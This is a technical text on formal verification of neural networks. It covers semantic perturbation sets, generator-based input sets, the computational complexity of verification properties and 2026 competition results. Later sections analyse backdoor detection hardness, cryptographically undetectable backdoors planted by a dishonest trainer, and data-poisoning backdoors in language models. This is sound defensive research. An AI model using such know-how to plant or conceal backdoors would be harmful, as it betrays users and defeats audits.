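A semantic input set consists of the pictures that can result from a real-world change, such as a turn of the camera, a change in the light or fog. A norm ball around a picture leaves out most of these changes and includes pictures that no camera could take, much as the input ranges in a fairness check can include applicants who do not exist. Researchers define a semantic input set with a formula or a second neural network that generates the pictures, and they place this formula or generator in front of the network they want to verify.

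### Why a ball has the wrong shape

Shifting a black-and-white picture sideways by one pixel changes pixels along the object's vertical edges from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The largest change to a pixel is therefore 1, so a ball around the original picture must have a radius of at least 1 to include the shifted one, and a ball that large contains every possible picture.

Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. A grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every other picture. If a classifier were robust at this radius for a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, it would have to label the grey picture both "dog" and "cat".

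Changes in lighting have a similar effect. Adding 0.2 to every pixel makes a picture brighter without changing what it shows, but a ball that includes the result must have about 25 times the usual radius of 2/255. A ball that large also includes the original picture under heavy noise, or with the faint outline of another object drawn over it, because each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph can change independently rather than all by the same amount.

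### A formula in front of the network

Let g(x₀, e) be the picture that results from changing x₀ by an amount e, such as an angle. The specification is

$$f(g(x_0, e))_y > f(g(x_0, e))_j \quad \text{for every } e \in E \text{ and every other label } j$$

where E is the range of allowed changes. The picture x₀ is fixed, so e is the only input to the combined network.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write g as extra layers. For a change in brightness b and contrast c, a pixel with value x becomes

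$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1), \qquad u = (1 + c)x + b$$

This is the small network from the earlier examples, used here to clip values to between 0 and 1. Since x is constant, u is linear in b and c. If the classifier is a ReLU network, the combined network is also a ReLU network, with b and c as its two inputs, so a complete verifier can decide the property exactly. The formulas for hue, saturation and lightness are also piecewise linear.

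Rotation is harder. After a turn by an angle θ, each pixel takes a weighted average of the original pixels around the point that it came from:

$$x'_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}\,x_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}, \qquad m_{kl} = \max(0,\, 1 - d_{kl}(\theta))$$

where d is the distance from the original pixel (k, l) to that point. The formula involves sines, cosines and square roots, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines, which are loose even over a range of two degrees.

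Wide ranges of rotation angles also cause a problem for bound propagation. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass certifies a set of pictures, it also certifies every blend of them. A vertical bar and the same bar turned by 90 degrees blend into a cross, which may belong to a different class. One pass therefore cannot certify the whole turn for a network that recognises crosses as a separate class.

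The range has to be split, and ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues instead compute each unit's limits on 100 small pieces, merge those limits, and draw one set of straight lines for all 100, which lets them certify half a degree at a time. The table shows the average change they could certify and the average change at which a grid search found an error.

| Change | Separate range for each pixel | Formula in front | Formula and splitting | Grid search finds an error |
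|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, colour photographs (degrees) | 1.7 | 21 | 58 | 87 |
| Lightness, colour photographs (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Rotation, traffic signs (degrees) | – | 0.04 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Rotation, colour photographs (degrees) | – | 0.006 | 14.8 | 37.5 |

The method in the first column calculates how much each pixel can change but doesn't account for the pixels all changing together. Accounting for this increased the certified change in hue twelvefold, even before splitting. The remaining gap to the grid search exists partly because Mohapatra and colleagues used incomplete verifiers. They also tested each picture against only one randomly chosen wrong label, while a full robustness certificate has to rule out every wrong label.

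Shifts by whole pixels don't require a verifier, because a program can try every shift. This took less than 1.5 seconds per picture. The same method doesn't work for angles, because a network that is correct at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong at an angle in between.

### Camera motion in MetaRoom

The MetaRoom benchmark starts from a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms. It projects the scan onto a virtual camera, which moves forwards or backwards by up to 0.00001 metres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The classifier, which distinguishes 20 kinds of object, must recognise the same object throughout the movement.

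The movement has one parameter, but Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's version instead gives each pixel its own range, from the lowest to the highest value it takes during the movement, for a total of 5,376 ranges. Like the first column of the table, this over-approximates the movement. A proof still holds for the camera because the ranges include every picture on its path, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera cannot take from anywhere on that path. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems in 2026, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples.

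Each range of positions is only 0.02 millimetres wide, so covering one centimetre of movement along a single line would take 500 certificates, each with its own pixel ranges. Even then, the certificates would apply only to the scanned room, under the lighting at the time of the scan.

### Between clear weather and fog

Weather has no formula as simple as the one for brightness. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a standard physical model of fog on a network that steers a car from camera images. The model reproduced their driving simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. They abandoned the model because a fog model used for verification must affect the steering as fog does, not just look like fog.

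Instead they took two pictures from the simulator at the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, and blended them:

$$x(s) = x_{clear} + s\,(x_{fog} - x_{clear}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

They did the same for night and for a low sun. The blend is linear, so putting it in front of the network adds no error. The error comes from bound propagation, which is incomplete, and they reduced it by splitting the range of s into 16 pieces.

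They trained two small networks for a highway and two for a city road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear weather and the other on all four conditions. A network passes verification if its steering along the route deviates on average from its clear-weather steering by no more than a tolerance. The tolerance is the constant steering error that would carry the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds, a time they fitted to test drives on the highway.

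The verdicts matched the test drives in all six highway cases and in four of the six on the city road. In the other two, the network drove safely in full fog and at night but failed verification. The specification lets the strength of the fog change at each of 133 positions, and Ghalan and colleagues found combinations that push the average deviation to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the failures were not due to loose bounds. Real fog does vary along a road, though rarely in the pattern that is worst for a particular network.

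In some cases, the deviation was within tolerance at full strength but exceeded it at an intermediate strength, so checking only the full condition would have missed the failure. For the city network trained only in clear weather, the deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at strength s = 0.41. For a low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60.

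Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But the conditions were at full strength on those laps, so pictures at intermediate strengths cannot have caused the failures. A simpler explanation is that the averaged criterion misses some failures at full strength. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths, so the failures there remain predictions. A 60% blend of a clear picture and a low-sun picture also may not look like any real position of the sun.

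### A generator in front of the network

A generative model can learn a change from examples when no formula describes it. It turns a few numbers z, called latent values, into a picture. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator G that takes the original picture as well, and define the input set as

$$S(x_0) = \{\,G(x_0,\; \mu(x_0) + z\,\sigma(x_0)) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta\,\}$$

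Here two further networks supply μ, the typical latent value for that picture, and σ, the spread around it. The verifier joins G to the classifier f and checks that f(G(…)) gives the correct label for every z in the ball. The ball is now in the space of latent values, where a small step can make a large but meaningful change to the picture.

Most image generators end in a sigmoid or a similar curve, so the combined network is not piecewise linear. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues first place loose bounds around each curve. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they run it through the real network. If the real network classifies it correctly, they tighten the bounds around that point and run the verifier again.

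Their competition benchmark uses handwritten digits and a learned shear, which slants the digit. The combined network has 792 inputs. The 784 pixels of the original digit stay fixed, so only the eight latent values vary. Six tools settled all 72 problems in 2026, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. A shear has a simple formula, so it doesn't really need a generator, but the same method applies to changes such as snow, which have no simple formula.

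In the cGAN benchmark, tools verify a generator itself. The generator takes a distance and four latent values and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network, trained alongside it, estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the input distance. Two tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. A proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, so the property can hold even if both have learned the same wrong appearance for a car at 20 metres.

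### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verified a complete control loop in this way. The controller keeps a small aircraft on the centre line of a runway, using wing-camera pictures reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The safety rule concerns the aircraft's position, but the controller receives only the 128 pixel values.

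The generator produces the picture from the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, its heading error θ and two latent values for everything else, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. The controller estimates p and θ from the picture and steers by the angle −0.74p − 0.44θ. Joining the two networks reduces the number of inputs from 128 to four.

Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all latent values, to within 0.0001, and used these to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. The steering ranges are almost exact, but rounding each step up to whole cells overestimates which states the aircraft can reach. The method can therefore prove that a cell is safe but not that it is unsafe.

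The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn.

A competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, reuses the combined network. The task is to check whether the output stays close to a set of simple linear formulas, which could then replace the network in further analysis. Nine tools answered all 60 problems correctly.

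### Why few parameters help

When an input set has few parameters, a verifier can split their ranges instead of splitting the network's units, as it can for the collision-avoidance networks. Cutting the range of each of five parameters into four pieces gives 1,024 boxes, however many pixels the pictures have. A larger network makes each pass slower but does not increase the number of boxes.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters in the networks | Settled by the best tools |
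|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| LinearizeNN (taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Learned shear | 8 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |

MetaRoom is the exception, and its tiny ranges do the work that few parameters do elsewhere.

Even sampling does well with so few inputs. SobolBox, one of the nine tools that solved LinearizeNN, reports a property as proved when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, so it is not sound. The organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on the cGAN problems as incorrect.

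Network size still limits verification, because bounds become looser as they pass through more layers. Ghalan and colleagues trained a large steering network, used it only to train smaller ones, and verified those. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also presents the method behind the shear benchmark, acknowledges that the classifiers it can verify are smaller than common image networks such as ResNet.

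### Pictures that the generator cannot produce

A certificate covers only the pictures that the formula or generator can produce. Suppose that a generator makes two-pixel pictures of uniform brightness, G(z) = (z, z), and that a controller steers by

$$f(x) = 10(x_2 - x_1)$$

The output is 0 for every z, so a verifier proves that the controller steers straight ahead for every picture the generator can produce. But the output is 1 for a real picture with the values (0.5, 0.6). The generator cannot produce this picture, although it can produce (0.55, 0.55), which is only 0.07 away.

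A generator can also produce unrealistic pictures. Katz, Corso and colleagues found that theirs often made flawed pictures when a latent value was close to −1 or 1, so they limited both values to between −0.8 and 0.8. Like the imaginary applicants in a fairness check, unrealistic pictures can cause false alarms but do not weaken a proof. Missing pictures are more dangerous because they make a property easier to prove. One of the team's early generators drew the runway only as it looks between two painted dashes, so a certificate based on it would not have covered the dashes.

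Counterexamples are easier to judge than proofs. As Wu, Tagomori and colleagues point out, a person can look at a counterexample image and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A proof provides no image to inspect, and any images the generator fails to produce remain unknown.

To measure the gap, Katz, Corso and colleagues again used a network verifier, this time to search for the closest picture the generator could make to each training picture, given the same position and heading. The generator's recall is the share of training pictures within a chosen distance of a generated one. For the generator they kept, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The faulty generator scored clearly worse, so the measure detects missing content. But as the two-pixel example shows, a small distance does not guarantee similar steering.

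One remedy is to allow some noise w around every generated picture and to verify

$$f(G(z) + w) \quad \text{for every allowed } z \text{ and every } \|w\|_2 \le r$$

where r is the largest gap. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining generated changes with noise in future work. In the two-pixel example, r = 0.071 gives outputs from −1 to 1, which correctly includes the real picture but no longer proves that the controller steers straight. The noise also makes every pixel an input again, which removes much of the advantage of having few parameters.

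Theory gives some reason to expect small gaps. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues cite a proof that a generator of their type can very probably come close to any real example of the change if its training loss on the whole population of pictures is low enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* warns that these conditions may not hold in practice, and proposes that people check both the learned changes and the counterexamples. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for mathematically describing all the pictures a system might meet.

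All these measurements also depend on the pictures collected. The taxiing data came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. Their generator might produce nothing close to a wet runway at dusk, but this would not lower the measured recall, because the data contains no such picture.

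## Computational hardness of each kind of property

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them can grow with their size. Most of the properties covered so far, from robustness to individual fairness, fall in one class, so they are about equally hard to decide in the worst case. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a network's output, belongs to a harder class. If the network's weights can vary as well as its inputs, the problem can no longer be expressed in the linear arithmetic that complete verifiers for ReLU networks rely on.

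### NP, co-NP and the levels above them

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes far longer. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A computer can check one proposed setting by substituting it into the formula, but trying every setting of 100 variables could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ checks.

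A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked efficiently. Deciding whether a network satisfies a specification is such a problem, because a counterexample shows that the answer is no. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is the complementary NP problem.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, and co-NP-complete is defined the same way for co-NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so translating it into another problem in polynomial time proves that the other problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Most researchers assume that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

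Some questions combine "there is" with "for every", such as whether there is a move that wins against every reply. A proposed move is not easy to check, because checking it means considering all the replies. Questions of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, and those that begin with "for every" and continue with "there is" make up Π₂ᵖ. Together they form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further switch between the two phrases adds a level, and complexity theorists usually assume that each level contains harder problems than the one below.

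### How a formula becomes a network

Take the formula

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot b \lor c \lor d)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause. Making b and c true satisfies all three.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a way to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. All it needs is copies of the small network from the earlier examples, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which clips a number to between 0 and 1. Each variable gets an input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network then computes

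- f(2z − 1) for the variable itself and f(1 − 2z) for its negation
- f(s) for each clause, where s is the sum of the clause's three values
- M(z), the sum of all the clause values.

If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. In the example, M is 3 when only b and c are true, and 2 when all four variables are false.

Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, but these cannot produce a high count when the formula has no solution, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the count. A variable or its negation has a positive value only if rounding makes it true, so a clause that is false after rounding had the value 0 before. No clause has a value above 1, before or after rounding.

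For a formula with m clauses, one more unit gives

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(M(z) - (m - 1))$$

The value h(z) is 1 when z is a solution, and it is zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that checks the safety rule "h(z) never exceeds 0" therefore decides whether the formula has a solution.

The same argument applies to robustness. Suppose a classifier has two scores, M(z) and the constant m − ½. When every input is 0.5, M is 0, so the classifier picks the second label. All inputs between 0 and 1 lie within 0.5 of this point, so the classifier is robust at this point with radius 0.5 exactly when no choice satisfies all the clauses. Rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other radius.

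Katz and colleagues stated in the 2017 Reluplex paper that this kind of problem is NP-complete. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found two errors in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). A part of the network that should have accepted only inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted everything in between. The proof also used a counterexample as the checkable evidence without showing that one can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off state of every unit as the evidence. A linear program then finds the input, and a standard theorem limits how many digits the input needs.

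They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. But if the number of ReLU units never exceeds a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

### Quantifiers set the ceiling

The equation y = ReLU(z) means the same as

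$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } y = z) \quad\text{or}\quad (z \le 0 \text{ and } y = 0)$$

A whole ReLU network is therefore a list of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and the list is about as long as the network's own description. A property adds "for every" or "there is" in front. In 1985, Eduardo Sontag proved that the number of switches between these two phrases determines how hard it is to decide such statements. Wurm uses this theorem to read off an upper limit for each property:

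| Property | Form of the question | Hardest possible class |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule or robustness | for every x | co-NP |
| Monotonicity or exact fairness | for every x and x′ | co-NP |
| A backdoor trigger exists | there is a trigger such that, for every x | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Every rejected applicant could gain approval by saving more | for every applicant there is a change | Π₂ᵖ |

Relational properties stay in co-NP because "for every x and x′" does not switch between "for every" and "there exists". The VNN-LIB format cannot express questions like the loan one in the last row, because its queries cannot combine "for every" with "there exists".

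The theorem gives only an upper bound on how hard a property is to verify. Proving that a property is that hard requires a separate translation of formulas into verification problems. The theorem also doesn't cover group fairness, which depends on what share of people a network approves. Wurm expects verifying such properties to be as hard as counting a formula's solutions, but does not prove it.

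### Monotonicity, fairness and secrets

To translate a formula into a monotonicity question, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and uses the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h(z) - t)$$

The property is that the output never falls when t rises and z stays the same.

- If the formula has no solution, h(z) is 0 for every z. The output is then ReLU(−t), which is 0 for every t, so it never falls.
- If the formula has a solution, h is 1 there. With z held at the solution, the output is 1 when t = 0 and 0 when t = 1, so it falls.

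The network is therefore monotone exactly when the formula has no solution. Two inputs are enough to prove a violation, so checking monotonicity is also in co-NP, which makes it co-NP-complete. Earlier work on rules extracted from networks established this.

Properties in the same complexity class can take different amounts of time to verify. A second copy of the network squares the number of on-off combinations, but this doesn't change the complexity class, since both numbers are exponential.

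Wurm also classifies what the paper calls counterfactual fairness. Its definition has no causal model, and only requires the decision to stay the same when a fixed linear formula flips the protected attribute, so it is close to exact individual fairness. Let t be the protected attribute, flipped by replacing t with 1 − t, and let the two labels have the scores

$$1 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h(z) + t - 1)$$

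If h is zero everywhere, the second score is always 2 and the decision never changes. At a solution, the second score is 0 for t = 1 and 2 for t = 0, so flipping t reverses the decision. Checking fairness in this sense is co-NP-complete too. Adding a causal model that is itself a ReLU network would keep the problem in co-NP.

The third property in this group, non-interference, comes from computer security. It requires that a program's public output not depend on its secret inputs. For example, a hospital might want a network's published estimate of waiting times to reveal nothing about any patient's diagnosis. If every input of h is secret, non-interference means that h is constant, which holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A tool that checks whether two networks are equivalent can check non-interference by comparing two copies of a network that share only their public inputs.

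Wurm considers exact non-interference too strict for trained networks, because a network will violate it, usually by a negligible amount, if the secret correlates with anything in its training data. Wurm proposes comparing two groups instead, such as people with and without a diagnosis, and requiring every output for one group to lie close to some output for the other. This condition has the form "for every, there is", which raises the upper bound on its complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A simpler alternative is to require that changing the secret moves the output by at most δ. This condition still has only a single "for every", so it stays in co-NP.

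### Backdoors as a search within a search

In a typical backdoor attack on an image classifier, the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values. Any picture that carries it gets the attacker's chosen label. Wurm's decision problem fixes the patch's position, a finite set of allowed pixel values and the target label, and asks:

*Is there a trigger such that, for every input, the network gives the target label once the trigger is in place?*

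Wurm shows that backdoor detection reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy by using the two scores from the robustness example, M and m − ½, with the second label as the target. The patch covers the inputs for some of the formula's variables and sets each to 0 or 1. A trigger works if every setting of the remaining variables leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. Deciding whether such a trigger exists is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, so backdoor detection is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

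Checking a single candidate trigger on all the inputs is ordinary verification. A scanner could run a complete verifier on every possible trigger, but a three-by-three-pixel greyscale patch with 256 brightness levels allows 256⁹ of them, or about 5 × 10²¹. The classification implies that if a polynomial number of verifier calls were always enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to roughly its second level. Under the usual assumption that it doesn't collapse, a scanner limited to a polynomial number of calls must sometimes miss a trigger or fail to reach an answer, though it may still find many real backdoors.

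Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse search by following gradients, so they treat pixel values as continuous, which can produce false alarms. In Wurm's network, an input of 0.5 makes a variable and its negation both false. The clause "u or not u or u" is true whether u is 0 or 1, so neither value works as a trigger, but 0.5 does. Wurm suggests that this may explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The explanation remains speculative because the paper tests it on one constructed formula and no trained network, and because an ordinary pixel could take the value 127/255, about 0.498, which has nearly the same effect in this example.

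The definition fits real backdoors imperfectly. It requires the trigger to work on every input, so a backdoor that works on 99% of pictures does not count. Wurm mentions an earlier procedure by Pham and Sun that handles success rates using sampling and bounds. A patch large enough to show a complete stop sign might also satisfy the definition, even in a network that nobody has tampered with.

### When the weights can vary

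All of this assumes fixed weights, but a fault can flip a bit in a device's memory, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. An engineer may therefore want to know whether the network is safe for all weights within some tolerance.

A weight multiplies the value of a unit. If both can vary, the network's description contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. Wurm shows how much this matters with networks that have no activation functions at all, for which ordinary verification takes only polynomial time. The input is fixed at 1, and a weight p on its connection to a unit gives that unit the value p. Another weight, q, appears in two places:

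- on a connection from the input, which produces the value q
- on a connection from the first unit, which produces the value qp.

The output condition can then require q = r, where r is a third weight, and qp = 1, which together force pr = 1. Sums of weights are also easy to express. Deciding whether a system of equations built from sums and such products has a solution is complete for ∃ℝ, the class that covers whether polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

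Finding a dangerous set of weights is ∃ℝ-complete, even when the tolerances shrink as the network grows. For ReLU networks, proving that no such weights exist is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. Therefore, no polynomial-size translation into a mixed-integer program can work for every network unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The proof needs a network that uses the same weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if every weight appears only once or if only one weight is faulty.

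Network repair has the same difficulty, because the new weights must work for every input. ProF, the fairness repair tool, avoids products of unknowns by fixing its bounds before searching for new weights.

### Rounded numbers and repeated steps

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, with linear specifications, the search for a counterexample remains NP-complete when numbers are rounded to a limited number of digits, as they are in computers. It also shows that rounding does not cause the increase in difficulty that many readers attributed to it after a 2021 result by Henzinger and colleagues. That result concerned PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

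The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when the specification refers to individual bits and the number format is part of the question instead of being fixed by the network. Including the format in the question matters because a short text can describe an enormous format. "1,000,000 bits" takes a few characters to write, but a single number in that format takes a million bits. The problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed range of exponents. For general floating-point numbers, its class is still unknown.

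The theorems of Alsmann and colleagues support the conclusion that rounding does not move the usual problem to a harder class. This is weaker than their own conclusion that sound tools for rounded arithmetic are feasible without asymptotic overhead. A solver could still be far slower on rounded numbers, because it cannot treat each on-off combination as an ordinary linear program.

Running a network repeatedly can make verification much harder still. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks that receive their own output as the next input, like a controller in a closed loop. Even if no layer has more than four units, estimating the worst output over a run is NP-hard when the number of steps is small enough to write them out one by one. If the number of steps is given in ordinary binary notation, which can describe exponentially long runs, the estimate becomes hard for NEXP, the exponential-time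 counterpart of NP. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always produce this estimate. The safety certificates for controllers avoid this obstacle because checking a proposed certificate function involves only one step, although finding a function that passes is then the hard part.

### What hardness rules out

These results concern the slowest cases, so they don't show that any particular network is infeasible to verify. A network built to encode a hard formula has little in common with a trained aircraft controller. Solvers for satisfiability and mixed-integer problems routinely handle large cases from industry, although both problems are NP-hard. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main problems at the 2026 competition.

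*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random changes to the weights do not eliminate the hard cases of exact verification, so these cases do not all depend on exact coincidences between weights. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on specially built examples but fast on average once random noise disturbs them.

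The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no assignment of the variables satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so the gap grows with m. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight has a total effect that also grows with m, but it is usually too small to close the gap. The chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. A complete verifier with polynomial average running time on every such noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP.

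Soltanalian limits the claim. The noise is small, an adversary still chooses the worst possible original network, and the theorem implies nothing about networks trained on real data. It also does not rule out fast algorithms when there are few inputs, few unstable neurons or a special architecture.

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs, because this limits how many linear pieces the network can have. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units has at most about 20 billion pieces, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ ways its units could be on or off. The maximum rises steeply with each added input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best general method, assuming that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

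Hardness rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. Better hardware or cleverer splitting can let a tool solve harder cases within its time limit, but cannot remove this barrier. The designer of a network can often avoid the hard cases by making the network smaller or training it to be easy to verify. An auditor who receives a finished network cannot do this, and the supplier could have deliberately made it hard to verify.

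Sälzer and Lange's result implies that every false property of a ReLU network has a counterexample of reasonable length. But if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers assume, some true properties have no proof of reasonable length in any format that a computer can check quickly. A verifier that writes out its proofs will then sometimes have to produce very large files, even if it searches perfectly.

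### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Cryptography depends on generating hard problems on demand, so it offers a way to produce hard networks, which worst-case results do not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier could hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key could then change the classifier's decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

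Goldwasser and colleagues consider two kinds of detector. The first can only run the network on inputs of its choice, and a backdoor based on digital signatures evades it in any classifier. The second also sees all the weights and the training data. They evade it for two specific methods of training networks with one hidden layer, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they cover only detectors that run in polynomial time. A complete verifier with unlimited time would still find the altered inputs.

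Neither this result nor Wurm's implies the other. Wurm's covers every possible network but does not establish how common the hard ones are. Goldwasser and colleagues construct particular networks that no efficient detector can distinguish from honestly trained ones.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls such backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, because a backdoored network can look exactly like a robust one even though every input has a nearby counterexample. A fast, sound verifier that could certify the honest networks as robust would expose the backdoored ones, since it could never certify those. So where a backdoor of this kind is undetectable even to someone with the weights, no fast, sound verifier can certify the honest networks either.

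The same argument also shows how verification can help. If a training method reliably produces networks that a fast verifier can certify, nobody can plant such a backdoor in them undetectably, as long as the changes it relies on are within the certified radius. A customer who insists on certificates is protected against it, but will also reject some networks that have no backdoor and are too hard to certify.

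Attackers who can only tamper with training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the network can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If the network learns the rule from these examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could plant an easy secret rule and the defender could recover it, but both failed with a cryptographically hard rule.

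The argument does not apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker can make such inputs very hard to find.

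## How large a network can be verified

The hardness results concern the worst case, so only experiments can show how large a trained network today's tools can handle. The annual competition is the best record of such experiments. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set during training). α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about VGG-16, but it failed to settle 77 of 200 problems about image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters.

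### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines. Each tool's team chose one of three equally priced machines, two with a single graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours, so benchmarks with many problems have short limits. The best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks receives 100 points, and the others receive a proportional share. The 18 VGG-16 problems together therefore count as much as the 1,080 sentence-classification problems in safeNLP.

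| Tool (place) | Score | Settled, of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck (2) | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT (3) | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9) | 665 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple, a basic tool that works without splitting, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the difficulty is in proving true properties.

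α,β-CROWN settled 94% of all problems, or 91% without safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. It settled every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including 100 problems built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Of the 209 problems it left open, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers.

People who verify their own networks should probably expect lower rates than the competition's, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and each team chooses its tool's settings. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning as an aim for future competitions.

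### Why parameter count misleads

The next table lists nine of the main benchmarks by the size of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov (drone) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
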